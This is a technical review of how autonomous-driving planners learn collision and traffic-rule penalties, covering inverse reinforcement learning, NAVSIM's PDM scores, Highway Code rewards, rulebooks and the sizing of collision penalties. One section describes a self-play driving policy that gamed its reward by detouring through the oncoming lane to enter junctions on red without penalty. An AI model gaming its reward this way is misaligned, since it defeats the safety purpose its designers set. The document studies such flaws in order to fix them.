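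### Penalties inferred from careful drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what drivers value from what they do, but this only partly makes up for the shortage of bad examples. Mathematically, the fact that drivers never hit anything only partly supports the conclusion that they want to avoid collisions.

The most common version in driving research is the maximum-entropy method. It describes each trajectory τ by features f₁(τ), f₂(τ), … such as speed, comfort and whether the car collides. The reward is their weighted sum, w·f(τ). The method assumes that drivers choose better trajectories more often, with probabilities

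P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Σⱼ exp(w·f(τⱼ))

where the sum runs over all the alternatives in the scene. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) generates a limited set of alternatives that start from the same state as the human driver, because summing over every possible trajectory is infeasible. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) also learns weights over a set of candidates, including weights for traffic rules and safety.

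The weights should make the recorded trajectory τ* as likely as possible. Its log-likelihood is

log P(τ*) = w·f(τ*) − log Σⱼ exp(w·f(τⱼ))

The derivative with respect to one weight wₖ is

fₖ(τ*) − Σⱼ P(τⱼ) fₖ(τⱼ)

Training adjusts the weight on each feature according to the feature's value in the recording minus its probability-weighted average over the alternatives. For example, if human drivers brake more gently than the current weights predict, the weight on gentle braking goes up.

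Let one feature be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with weight w_c. No recorded driver collides, so the derivative with respect to w_c is −P(collision), where P(collision) is the total probability the model assigns to colliding alternatives.

If none of the alternatives collide either, the derivative is exactly zero. The weight stays at its initial value, or regularisation pulls it to zero. The model then learns nothing about collisions from thousands of hours of careful driving, and it will score a path through the van by its speed and comfort. This can easily happen when the software generates only sensible alternatives.

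The result is different if some alternatives involve a collision. Suppose the driver could wait, pass the van or clip it, and chose to pass, and that all other features are equal across the three options. The probability of clipping the van is e^(w_c)/(2 + e^(w_c)), and the log-likelihood of the recording is −log(2 + e^(w_c)).

| Collision weight | Predicted probability of clipping the van | Log-likelihood of the recorded pass |
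|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | −1.09861 |
| −5 | 0.34% | −0.69651 |
| −10 | 0.0023% | −0.69317 |
| −20 | 0.0000001% | −0.69315 |

The likelihood keeps improving as the collision weight falls, so no finite weight is best. Below −10 the improvement is too small to matter, but when a planner weighs collisions against delay, a penalty of 20 still counts twice as much as a penalty of 10. The data are enough to tell that a collision is worse than the alternatives, but not how much worse.

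In practice, the learned collision weight w_c depends on the training settings, so it does not measure how much the drivers dislike collisions. With a step size of 1, the weight reaches about −6.2 after 1,000 steps and −13.1 after a million. Regularisation makes it converge, but to a value that depends on the regularisation strength. Adding λw_c² to the loss gives about −2.3 for λ = 0.01 and −4.1 for λ = 0.001.

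If the data included some real collisions, the fitted weight would be finite but not necessarily meaningful. It would be −8.5 if drivers in this situation clipped the van once in 10,000 times, and −13.1 if they clipped it once in a million. Most drivers who clip a van do so by mistake, but the method treats their carelessness as a milder dislike of collisions.

As a practical shortcut, *A hierarchical behavior prediction framework at signalized intersections* (2021) replaces the average over the alternatives with the features of the single most likely trajectory. Training then stops changing the collision weight once a collision is no longer the most likely choice, so the penalty can end up just large enough to make another trajectory more likely. The paper also requires every weight to be non-negative. If the features measure costs, this prevents the model from rewarding a collision but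 still allows a penalty of zero.

#### What the literature on identifiability adds

A reward is identifiable if the observed behaviour determines it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) explains that rewards generally aren't identifiable. Ng and Russell noticed early on that many reward functions account for the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them also leaves the best policy unchanged.

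Rescaling all the weights together is harmless because the balance between collisions and delay stays the same. The ambiguity in the collision weight is more serious, because changing that weight alone hardly changes the predicted behaviour in the recorded scenes.

The maximum-entropy method removes some of the ambiguity. Arora and Doshi describe it as choosing the least committed distribution over trajectories whose average features match the demonstrations. For speed or comfort, a finite weight is usually enough to match the average. But the recorded collision rate is zero, and finite weights give every trajectory some probability, including those with collisions, so matching that rate exactly would require an infinite penalty.

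Even the ordinary weights depend on an assumption about how consistently people drive. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2020) multiplies the reward by a number β, which is large if the demonstrators choose almost perfectly and small if they choose erratically. Only the product of β and the weights affects the likelihood, so doubling β and halving every weight leaves all the predictions unchanged.

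Choosing the smallest reward that fits the data would favour a low penalty for collisions, when it should be high. Ng and Russell's method, as Arora and Doshi describe it, favours rewards with small values, along with a clear margin between the best action and the next best. The preference for small values is reasonable for most features, but not for collisions.

The usual checks can miss this difference. Arora and Doshi warn that counting how often two policies choose the same action understates a disagreement in a single state, even if the outcome depends on that state. Penalties of 3 and 30 would lead to the same choice in nearly every recorded scene. They could lead to different choices behind a van that stays stopped for ten minutes, when the delay is long enough that squeezing through an uncertain gap begins to look worthwhile.

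Preference learning, which also uses only the order, has the same limitation. A common loss is −log σ(r_safe − r_collision), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in rewards into a probability. If the collision loses every comparison, this loss keeps falling as the gap between the two rewards widens.

### Whether large models can generalise from related data

The discussion so far assumes that the model learns about collisions only from the driving data. A large model pretrained on text, images and video has already been exposed to collisions, so it might need few or no examples of them in the driving data.

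Liu and Feng treat this as one of three ways to address the curse of rarity. They point out that people learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, and suggest that a sufficiently capable system could reason from normal events to rare ones. That figure somewhat understates human training, because learner drivers have already spent many years avoiding obstacles on foot. But pretraining could give a model similar prior knowledge. If a network already represents whether two objects overlap, it needs only a few driving examples to connect overlap with a low score. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only the noise in learning from a given data set, not what the model knew beforehand.

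A good feature can have the same effect in a much smaller model. If software computes whether the car overlaps another object, a single weight applies to collisions with vans, cyclists and walls, even kinds of collision that never occurred in training. Arora and Doshi note that a reward function generally transfers to new conditions better than a policy does, because small changes in the environment can make a policy useless. They also stress that the result depends on the quality of the features. For example, if the system doesn't detect a cyclist, it computes no overlap when the car hits them.

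There is little experimental evidence on transfer. Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to challenge one driving system, then used the same traffic, without retraining it, to test another. The tests still estimated the crash rate accurately, and about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. This shows generalisation between vehicles in critical moments, but for the objection to hold, a model would have to generalise from uneventful driving to crashes.

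The learned traffic model that Liu, Prato and Markkula tested did not produce realistic crash rates, even though its training data contained many near misses. This result may not carry over to models with much broader pretraining.

In the 2024 version of their article, Liu and Feng call language and vision-language models promising but say that hallucination, the confident output of false statements, is an unsolved problem. General-purpose models have improved much since then, so this caution is weak evidence about current ones. A direct test would be to withhold one kind of violation from a pretrained model's driving data and check whether the model gives that violation a low score.

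A model that passed such a test would still have the difficulties with distance and scale. It can learn that hitting a van is bad without learning to locate the van's side to within a few centimetres or to judge how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a small risk of contact. If a map or an annotation gives the van's position, a short formula can check for an overlap without any training.

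## Writing the safety terms by hand

A computer can detect whether a car hits a van by checking whether their shapes overlap. This check needs the positions and sizes of both vehicles but no example of a collision, so a hand-written rule can cover violations that are missing from the recordings.

In the simplest case, both vehicles point straight along the street, and each is a rectangle seen from above. Let Δx be the distance between their centres along the street and Δy the distance across it. With lengths L₁ and L₂ and widths W₁ and W₂, the rectangles overlap if

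|Δx| < (L₁ + L₂)/2 and |Δy| < (W₁ + W₂)/2

For a car 1.8 metres wide and a van 2 metres wide, the second limit is 1.9 metres. A car that passes the van with 80 centimetres to spare keeps its centre 2.7 metres from the van's. If the car drove one metre closer, the distance would be 1.7 metres and it would hit the van. If the vehicles point in different directions, the software compares their extents along the four directions of their sides. The rectangles overlap only if the extents overlap in all four.

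The overlap rule gives the path that clips the van a score of 0, whereas the straight line fitted to safe passes gave it 0.95. The rule also puts the boundary between a tight pass and a collision in the right place if the positions are accurate. The developer still has to decide which violations to check and how to combine the results.

### The PDM score

NAVSIM's PDM score combines five sub-scores. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, list the thresholds.

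| Sub-score | Value | Role |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 if the car overlaps a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle; 0.5 if it overlaps a static object; otherwise 1 | Gate |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area; otherwise 1 | Gate |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route divided by a safe upper bound, limited to between 0 and 1 | Weight 5 |
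| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if it ever falls below 1 second at constant speed and heading; otherwise 1 | Weight 5 |
| Comfort (C) | 0 if the motion exceeds any of seven limits; otherwise 1 | Weight 2 |

The collision rule ignores some collisions that are not the car's fault, such as when another vehicle hits the car while it is stopped. Three of the seven comfort limits are 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration, 2.40 m/s² for speeding up and 4.05 m/s² for braking. The other four cover jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and how abruptly the car turns.

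The benchmark takes its upper bound for progress from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, and ignores progress if the bound is below five metres. *PlanWAM* (2026) instead describes progress as normalised within the set of proposals. Under that version, adding a faster proposal can lower the score of an unchanged trajectory.

The formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

A trajectory with a progress of 0.8 and full marks on everything else scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.917. If a trajectory makes full progress but one corner of the car leaves the drivable area, the score is 1 × 0 × 12/12, which is 0.

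*Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the averaged terms, unlike the gates, can be traded off against each other, for example comfort against progress. The weights determine how much each term counts. Failing the time-to-collision rule lowers the average by 5/12 (0.42), the same as making no progress. Failing the comfort rule lowers it by 0.17, the same as losing 40 per cent of the possible progress. An emergency stop at 8 m/s² therefore lowers the score, but far less than hitting someone does.

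In the example of the stopped van, the car that waits covers 10 metres in four seconds and the car that passes covers 20. If 20 metres is the upper bound, the waiting car's progress score is 0.5. Its time to collision never falls below about 1.8 seconds, so with smooth braking its total score is (2.5 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.79. A pass that stays within all the limits scores 1, and one that clips the van scores 0.

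### The extended PDM score

The benchmark's second version adds two gates and replaces the comfort term with three others:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC)/16

*CodeWAM* (2026) gives most of the new definitions:

- Driving direction compliance (DDC) concerns travel in an oncoming lane outside junctions. The value is 1 if the car covers less than 2 metres there within one second, 0.5 for 2 to 6 metres, and 0 for 6 metres or more.
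- Traffic light compliance (TLC) is 0 if the simulated car crosses an area that the evaluator has marked as closed by a red light.
- Lane keeping (LK) is 0 if the car stays more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane for 2 seconds, not counting junctions.
- History comfort (HC) applies comfort limits to the plan joined to the car's recorded motion. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) puts the length of that earlier motion at 1.5 seconds. A plan that begins with a jolt can therefore fail even if it is smooth from then on.
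- Extended comfort (EC) compares the plans made at two successive moments. It is 1 only if every motion feature, such as acceleration or jerk, differs by less than its limit.

According to *PlanWAM*, the waiver mentioned earlier gives the planner a 1 on any sub-score where the recorded human driver scores 0. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that this avoids penalties for annotation errors and for valid behaviour, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass a static obstacle.

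That is the situation behind the van, but the definitions, taken literally, give erratic results there. A car passing at 5 m/s covers 5 metres of the oncoming lane in one second, so its driving direction score is 0.5. It also fails the lane-keeping rule. The scores below assume a progress of 0.5 for waiting and full marks on everything else.

| Planned trajectory | What the recorded driver did | DDC | LK | EPDMS |
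|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | Waited or passed | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Pass at 5 m/s | Waited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Pass at 5 m/s | Passed at 5 m/s | 0.5 | 1 (waived) | 0.50 |
| Pass at 6 m/s | Waited | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass at 6 m/s | Passed at 6 m/s | 1 (waived) | 1 (waived) | 1.00 |

The waiver applies only when the human driver scores exactly 0, and a driver who passes slowly scores 0.5. Copying that driver therefore scores half as much as copying one who passed slightly faster. Whether passing scores higher than waiting depends on whether one person passed and how fast.

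Publications don't always agree on the formula. *WAM-Flow* (2025) prints a version with a divisor of 22, in which lane keeping has a weight of 5 and can take any value between 0 and 1. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) and *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* both give it a weight of 2 and allow only the values 0 and 1, which fits the divisor of 16 in *CodeWAM*. A complete lane-keeping failure lowers the score by 0.23 under the first version and 0.125 under the second, so a developer should take the formula from the benchmark's code.

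### What the formulas miss

#### Missing or inaccurate scene data

A rule can only use facts that the data contain. *ECoSim* (2026) applies the extended score to recordings from Waymo, but its evaluation doesn't cover the state of the traffic lights, so it sets traffic light compliance to 1 for every trajectory, even if the car runs a red light. The benchmark also switches off lane keeping at junctions because, as *DriveVLA-M0* explains, the annotated lane centres may be unreliable there.

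Even the overlap test depends on accurate bounding boxes. In the CARLA simulator, the box of a light pole can extend over the lane, so an overlap rule would report a collision where a car could drive through. Real roads have no annotations, so the car has to apply the rules to its own detections or use a scorer trained to imitate the rules.

#### Traffic that does not react

*BLUE* (2026) points out that NAVSIM's replayed traffic leaves out longer interactions and errors that build up as the car drives. The replay can also produce false collisions, as with the oncoming driver who doesn't brake for the passing car.

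Guo and colleagues checked how well the scores predict closed-loop driving. They tested 20 versions of their planner, from different stages of training, on Bench2Drive, whose 220 short routes each contain a dangerous situation. The overall score and the progress sub-score correlated positively with closed-loop results. But the collision and time-to-collision sub-scores correlated negatively, so versions that looked safer against replayed traffic tended to drive worse in the closed-loop test.

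Guo and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that traffic in the replay doesn't react to the planner. Another possibility is that the more cautious versions hesitated and ran out of time. The result shows that a higher collision sub-score is not enough to conclude that a planner has become safer. We can't conclude from it that the collision rule is harmful, because all the versions came from late in the training of one planner and may have differed little in safety.

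*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* replaces replayed traffic with traffic that reacts to the car. This removes some false collisions, but the planner still can't revise its trajectory during the four seconds. *CodeWAM* reports results from the non-reactive setting, so two extended PDM scores may be based on different assumptions about traffic.

#### Averages that hide collisions

A gate prevents good progress from making up for a collision in the same scene, but not in a different scene, because the benchmark averages the scores of all scenes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner with PDM scores as labels and reached an average of 95.1, or 95.6 with additional simulated data. Human drivers score 94.8 on the same test set.

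The planner that scored 95.1 does better than the humans on progress, with 92.9 against roughly 87.5. On collisions it scores 99.2 and the humans score 100, so it has at-fault collisions in at least 0.8 per cent of scenes, or about 100 of the 12,000. It loses the same number of points for leaving the drivable area.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the planner, because the replayed traffic fits the human trajectory perfectly and some of the planner's collisions may be false. But even if all of them were real, the planner's average score would still be higher than the human average. Anyone using the score to judge safety should therefore look at the collision count separately.

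#### The same zero for different harms

A car that puts one wheel over the kerb while cutting a corner scores 0, the same score as a car that hits a pedestrian at full speed. Abouelazm and colleagues criticise rewards with a single fixed collision penalty for the same reason, because they treat a low-speed bump like a high-speed collision with pedestrians.

This matters most when every option breaks a rule. If a child runs into the road and the car can either mount an empty kerb or hit the child, both trajectories score 0 and the choice between them is arbitrary. Likewise, in training, a planner gets no credit for replacing a severe violation with a mild one. The score has to record which violation occurred before penalties can reflect the harm, and choosing those penalties is a separate problem.

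### Missing rules and loopholes

The extended PDM score has no sub-score for speeding, stop signs or giving way. A car that takes another driver's right of way loses no points as long as its time to collision stays above one second. A planner might still learn these rules, because ignoring them leads to collisions.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tested this with self-play, in which copies of one policy drive the vehicles in a simulation and learn from the rewards they collect. They used a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes, and their main model gathered the equivalent of 57 years of driving. The reward included penalties for collisions, hitting the road edge and crossing a red light's stop line, but none for ignoring a stop or give-way line.

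They then set up 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a main road and one on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the encounters the vehicle on the main road gave way to the one on the side road. Hiding the give-way lines from the policy changed the outcome only once. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority, which works among copies of itself but could be dangerous with human drivers who expect it to give way.

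It treated pedestrians similarly. It yielded to 85 per cent of those already on a crossing, mostly by driving behind them, but stopped for only 39 per cent of those waiting at the kerb.

The missing rule is hard to write. Sisask and colleagues say they have yet to find a general algorithm for deciding whether a vehicle yielded at a stop line. Checking whether the car slowed down isn't enough, because a car may cross an empty junction without slowing and do nothing wrong, or slow for a bend without yielding to anyone. They suggest learning such behaviour from human driving instead.

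#### Driving around a red light

This study did have a rule for traffic lights. The simulation represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any vehicle that touched the line while it was red. The line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy sometimes moved into that lane, drove past the end of the line and entered the junction on red without a penalty. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a policy finds a high-scoring behaviour that defeats the purpose of the reward.

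The reward also penalized driving against the direction of the lane, which the detour required. This penalty was at most about 0.025 per tenth of a second, so it came to no more than 0.25 for a one-second detour, while the penalty for crossing the red line could reach 1. When the researchers tested the policy in CARLA, which detects red-light violations differently, some of the detours were recorded as violations. They inspected 110 violations by hand and attributed about 16 per cent to the detour.

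The other 84 per cent or so came from a difference between the training rule and CARLA's definition of running a red light. In these cases, the car had crossed the stop line before the light turned red, which the training rule allowed, but had not fully entered the junction by then, which CARLA counts as a violation. Most of the recorded violations therefore didn't involve evading the rule, and many were probably not very dangerous. Testing the policy only with the training rule would have revealed neither problem.

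To close the loophole, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. The extended PDM score would already penalise many of these detours, because its driving direction rule penalises driving more than two metres in the oncoming lane. A loophole in one rule may not matter if another rule penalises the same behaviour, so a developer should test the rules together, preferably against definitions not used in training.

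It is unclear how often to expect such tricks. Gigaflow, the earlier self-play system that the study tried to reproduce, had very few red-light violations, even though it used a very similar rule as far as the researchers know. Gigaflow's model was about ten times as large and trained on different maps.

### The UK Highway Code as a reward

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, wrote parts of the UK Highway Code as logical conditions and used them as rewards. They first trained a model with about two billion parameters to copy the throttle and steering of an automated driver in CARLA. They then improved it by reinforcement learning with three rules:

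- Rule 125 (safe speed): the car must not exceed the lowest of four limits, for the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- Rule 126 (following distance): the gap must be at least a basic stopping distance multiplied by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle. If the basic distance is 12 metres and a wet road has the largest factor, say 2, the car must keep 24 metres.
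- Rule H (hierarchy of road users): the car must slow down in certain situations where it has to give way, such as when a pedestrian is waiting to cross the road it is turning into.

A separate vision-language model looks at each image and lists facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing". The software then projects the result of each candidate action a short time ahead and gives each applicable rule +1 if the car obeys it and −1 if it doesn't. The reward is

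R = (average over applicable rules) + 0.05 × (share of rules obeyed) − ‖a − a*‖²

where a is the candidate action and a* is what the automated driver did. If two rules apply and the car breaks one, the first two terms add up to 0.025. If it obeys both, they add up to 1.05.

On about 3,600 images kept for testing, the best training method raised the share of rule checks that the model passed from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent. The largest change was in giving way (Rule H). The model broke this rule in every case where it applied after imitation alone, and in none after the rule-based training. The score for following distance rose only from 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1.

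These results support the idea that a model can learn from rules what demonstrations lack, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. The same evaluator supplied the rewards and the test results, so an error in the rules or in the list of facts would affect both. For example, compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent, but Dagda and colleagues describe collecting data in clear and rainy weather, so some of the "icy" roads may have been wet instead.

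Driving slowly also makes all three rules easier to satisfy, and the reward has no term for progress. The best version braked in 38.7 per cent of straight driving, compared with about 30 per cent for the other two training methods. The model was never tested in closed loop, so it isn't clear whether it gives way at the right moments or brakes too much in general.

#### Removing one rule at a time

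To see what each rule contributes, Dagda and colleagues retrained the best version with one rule missing from the reward.

| Rules in the reward | Rule H violations | Rule 125 violations | Rule 126 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without Rule H | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without Rule 125 | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without Rule 126 | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

They conclude that each rule mainly teaches the behaviour it describes. This fits following distance, where violations rise clearly only when Rule 126 is missing. It doesn't fit Rule H, whose violations rise almost as much when a different rule is missing (to 5.4 or 4.4 per cent) as when Rule H itself is missing.

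For the test set, the paper doesn't state what these numbers are percentages of. If they are percentages of the situations in which Rule H applies, a model trained with only the speed and distance rules gives way about 94 per cent of the time. If they are percentages of all images, 6.1 per cent could mean that the model almost never gives way without Rule H, and that leaving out either of the other rules is nearly as harmful. Either way, the rules affect each other's results, so a developer who adds or removes one should measure compliance with all of them again.

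### Exceptions and ordered rules

Suppose the centre line beside the stopped van is solid. German traffic law generally forbids crossing it, but Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, note an exception for situations such as a blocked lane. If the reward treats crossing the line as a gate, the car waits behind the van indefinitely, but if it applies only a small penalty, the car may cross whenever that saves a few seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues found that the published rewards they reviewed had no mechanism for relaxing a rule or complying with several traffic laws at once.

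One response is to rank the rules by importance instead of giving them weights. The simplest version is a lexicographic order, in which the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they are equal. No amount of progress can then outweigh a collision. But every rule needs its own rank, so, as Abouelazm and colleagues point out, two rules can't be treated as equally important.

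A rulebook, introduced by Censi and colleagues in 2019, is more flexible. It is a set of rules, each with a measure of how badly a trajectory violates it, and a ranking that can leave some rules tied. One trajectory is better than another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. In the child example, "do not hit people" ranks above "stay on the road", so mounting the empty kerb is better, whereas the PDM score gives both options 0.

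Ranking alone doesn't solve the problem of the van, because the order has to change with the situation. If "do not cross a solid line" ranks above "make progress", the car still waits. If the order is reversed, the car crosses solid lines whenever that helps it make progress.

A strict order also handles uncertainty badly. Passing the van always carries some risk of contact. If avoiding collisions comes first, even a tiny difference in risk outweighs any delay, so the car would never pass anything. Treating risks below a threshold as zero avoids this, but someone has to choose the threshold. The lexicographic method in Abouelazm and colleagues' review needs one tuned by hand for each goal.

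#### A rulebook inside a reward

Bogdoll and colleagues built a reward that changes with the situation. It normally gives full weight to three rules: avoid collisions, stay in the lane and stay on the road. When the car approaches an obstacle, the weights of the lane and road rules fall from 1 to 0.1, which reduces the penalty for leaving the lane or road, while the collision rule keeps its full weight.

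They tested this in 1,000 CARLA scenarios, each with an object blocking the lane somewhere along an 80-metre route. The car had to go around the object and return to its lane. A policy that controlled acceleration and steering directly failed to learn the task, and adding the rulebook had no clear effect. A policy that chose whole trajectories performed much better, and adding the rulebook improved it further. Most of the remaining failures came from returning to the lane too early.

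The rulebook therefore helped, but the change to trajectories helped more. The test also left out the hardest part of handling an exception, recognising when it applies, because the system was given the information that an obstacle was ahead. On a real road, the software would have to distinguish a parked van from the last car in a queue at a red light, where crossing the solid line would be illegal and dangerous.

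Turning ranks into weights also loses the strict order. The lane penalty grows with the distance driven outside the lane, so it can exceed the penalty for a collision. If the rules' other scaling factors were equal and the distance were in metres, driving ten metres outside the lane would incur the same penalty as hitting the van. Whether the car goes around the van safely then depends on the size of each penalty as well as the order of the rules.

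## Setting the size of the collision penalty

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from a whole drive, so a collision penalty has to outweigh whatever the car gains by risking a collision. Neither recordings of careful drivers nor a gate can determine how large that penalty should be. In the van example, the PDM score is 0 for a collision, 0.79 for waiting and 1 for passing, so trying to pass scores higher on average if the chance of a collision is below 21 per cent.

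In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues propose eight checks for reward functions, two of which concern the size of the collision penalty. They applied these two to nine published reward functions, after writing to the researchers for details missing from the publications.

### The order test

The order test compares the return of a car that drives normally until it crashes halfway to its destination with the return of a car that never leaves its parking space. Almost everyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

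In CIRL, a driving system from 2018, the collision penalty was small compared with the reward for speed. Ten times a second, the car received a reward equal to its speed in km/h, and it lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle. At 60 km/h, 0.17 seconds of driving earned enough to offset that penalty. Knox and colleagues estimate a return of 16,900 for crashing halfway along a one-kilometre route and 0 for staying parked.

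Few of these penalties seem to be based on an estimate of harm. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the planner drove acceptably.

### The indifference test

A reward function that passes the order test may still have too small a penalty. The indifference test finds the success rate p at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

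G(idle) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the return of each drive. For every crash there are p/(1 − p) completed trips, and the crash itself happens after half a trip, so the distance driven per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

Suppose a 10 km trip is worth 100 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −200 if it crashes. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked have the same average return when 100p − 200(1 − p) = 0, so p = 2/3. This is two completed trips per crash, or 25 km per crash. Any planner that drives further than that between crashes has a higher average return than a parked car.

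For one car, the US crash rate given earlier works out to about 490,000 km per police-reported crash. If the developer requires 800,000 km per collision, which is 80,000 trip lengths, the crash value must be about −8 million.

#### Results for the published rewards

Only two of the nine reward functions passed the order test. The indifference point was 1.02 km per collision for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and 0.11 km for a system that crosses junctions. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of legally drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that of these drunk teenagers, and even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour driving over parking for a planner that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do.

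The appendix misprints the return for the LeTS-Drive crash as −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, and this value leads to the published 1.02 km.

The comparison per kilometre is somewhat harsh, because the two tasks covered only about 40 and 20 metres of difficult driving. But the junction reward still does badly when measured per trip, with a threshold of one crash per 5.6 crossings. That figure assumes a time limit of 20 seconds. Where something blocked the view, the limit was 60 seconds, so the penalty for staying put was 3 points instead of 1. If a crossing still takes four seconds, the threshold becomes one crash per 2.4 crossings, so the reward permits more risk where the car can see less.

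#### Choosing the threshold

At the indifference point, driving is no better than not driving. Most people who drive evidently think the trip is worth more than the risk, so the average driver's crash rate is a stricter threshold than society applies to people. Knox and colleagues instead suggest rough bounds based on society allowing sober 16-year-olds to drive but not drunk ones, which puts society's threshold between about 2,000 and 75,000 km per collision.

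They also suggest expressing every part of the reward in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. NHTSA's figures for 2024 work out to about 0.6 deaths per 100 reported crashes, so deaths alone come to roughly $74,000 per crash. If a 10 km trip is worth $20, the threshold is about 37,000 km per collision. Including injuries and damage would raise it. A crash value of −8 million therefore makes more sense as a safety requirement than as an estimate of the harm.

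### Reward functions from 2025 and 2026

Recent reward functions are often simpler, but most of their collision penalties are still small. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) give the car up to 100 points for completing its route. A collision ends the drive and deducts one point, so crashing halfway scores 49. They argue that the best possible return still comes from finishing without an infraction. That is true, but it doesn't help when no perfect option exists. Suppose the car is halfway along its route behind a van that never moves, and the gap beside the van may be too narrow. Trying the gap has a higher expected return than waiting unless the chance of a crash exceeds 98 per cent.

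*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision, and lets the car continue after a collision. A car that collides once and then reaches the goal therefore gets a total of 0.25, more than a car that stays parked. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

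The self-play reward of Sisask and colleagues gives 0.25 for each of up to eight waypoints and subtracts C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting a vehicle at v metres per second. During training, they draw C at random between 0 and 1 so that the simulation includes both careful and reckless drivers. They set C to 1 for testing. At 10 m/s, the reward fails the order test whenever C is below 0.5. Some of these failures are intentional, because low values of C are meant to produce reckless drivers.

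Three other reward functions combine a terminal reward with continuous terms such as progress or speed. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 1 for arriving and between −0.5 and −1 for a collision, depending on speed.

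Under the table's assumptions, a crash ends the trip and a parked car receives zero reward. For the last three reward functions, the table includes only the final rewards.

| Reward function | Trip completed | Crash halfway | Order test | Trip lengths per collision at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and colleagues | 100 | 49 | Fails | None: any crash rate beats parking |
| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | 1 | −0.75 | Passes | 1.25 |
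| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −1 | Passes | 1.5 |
| Sisask and colleagues, C = 1, 10 m/s | 2 | −1 | Passes | 1.0 |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | 100 | −50 | Passes | 1.0 |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, pedestrian | 25 | −15 | Passes | 1.1 |
| *Balancing Progress and Safety*, half of top speed | 1 | −0.75 | Passes | 1.25 |

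Six of the seven pass the order test under these assumptions, but their thresholds are extremely low. With a penalty of one trip length per collision, a planner that crashed on two trips out of three would score as well as a parked car. The trips are also short. Cornelisse and colleagues use nine-second trips, so 1.5 trip lengths is well under a kilometre.

The continuous terms could turn some of the passes into failures. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, for example, subtracts the square of the distance to the destination at every step. If that distance is in metres and unscaled, a car waiting ten metres short of its goal loses 100 points per step, twice the collision penalty. A crash that ended the drive would then lose fewer points than continuing to wait.

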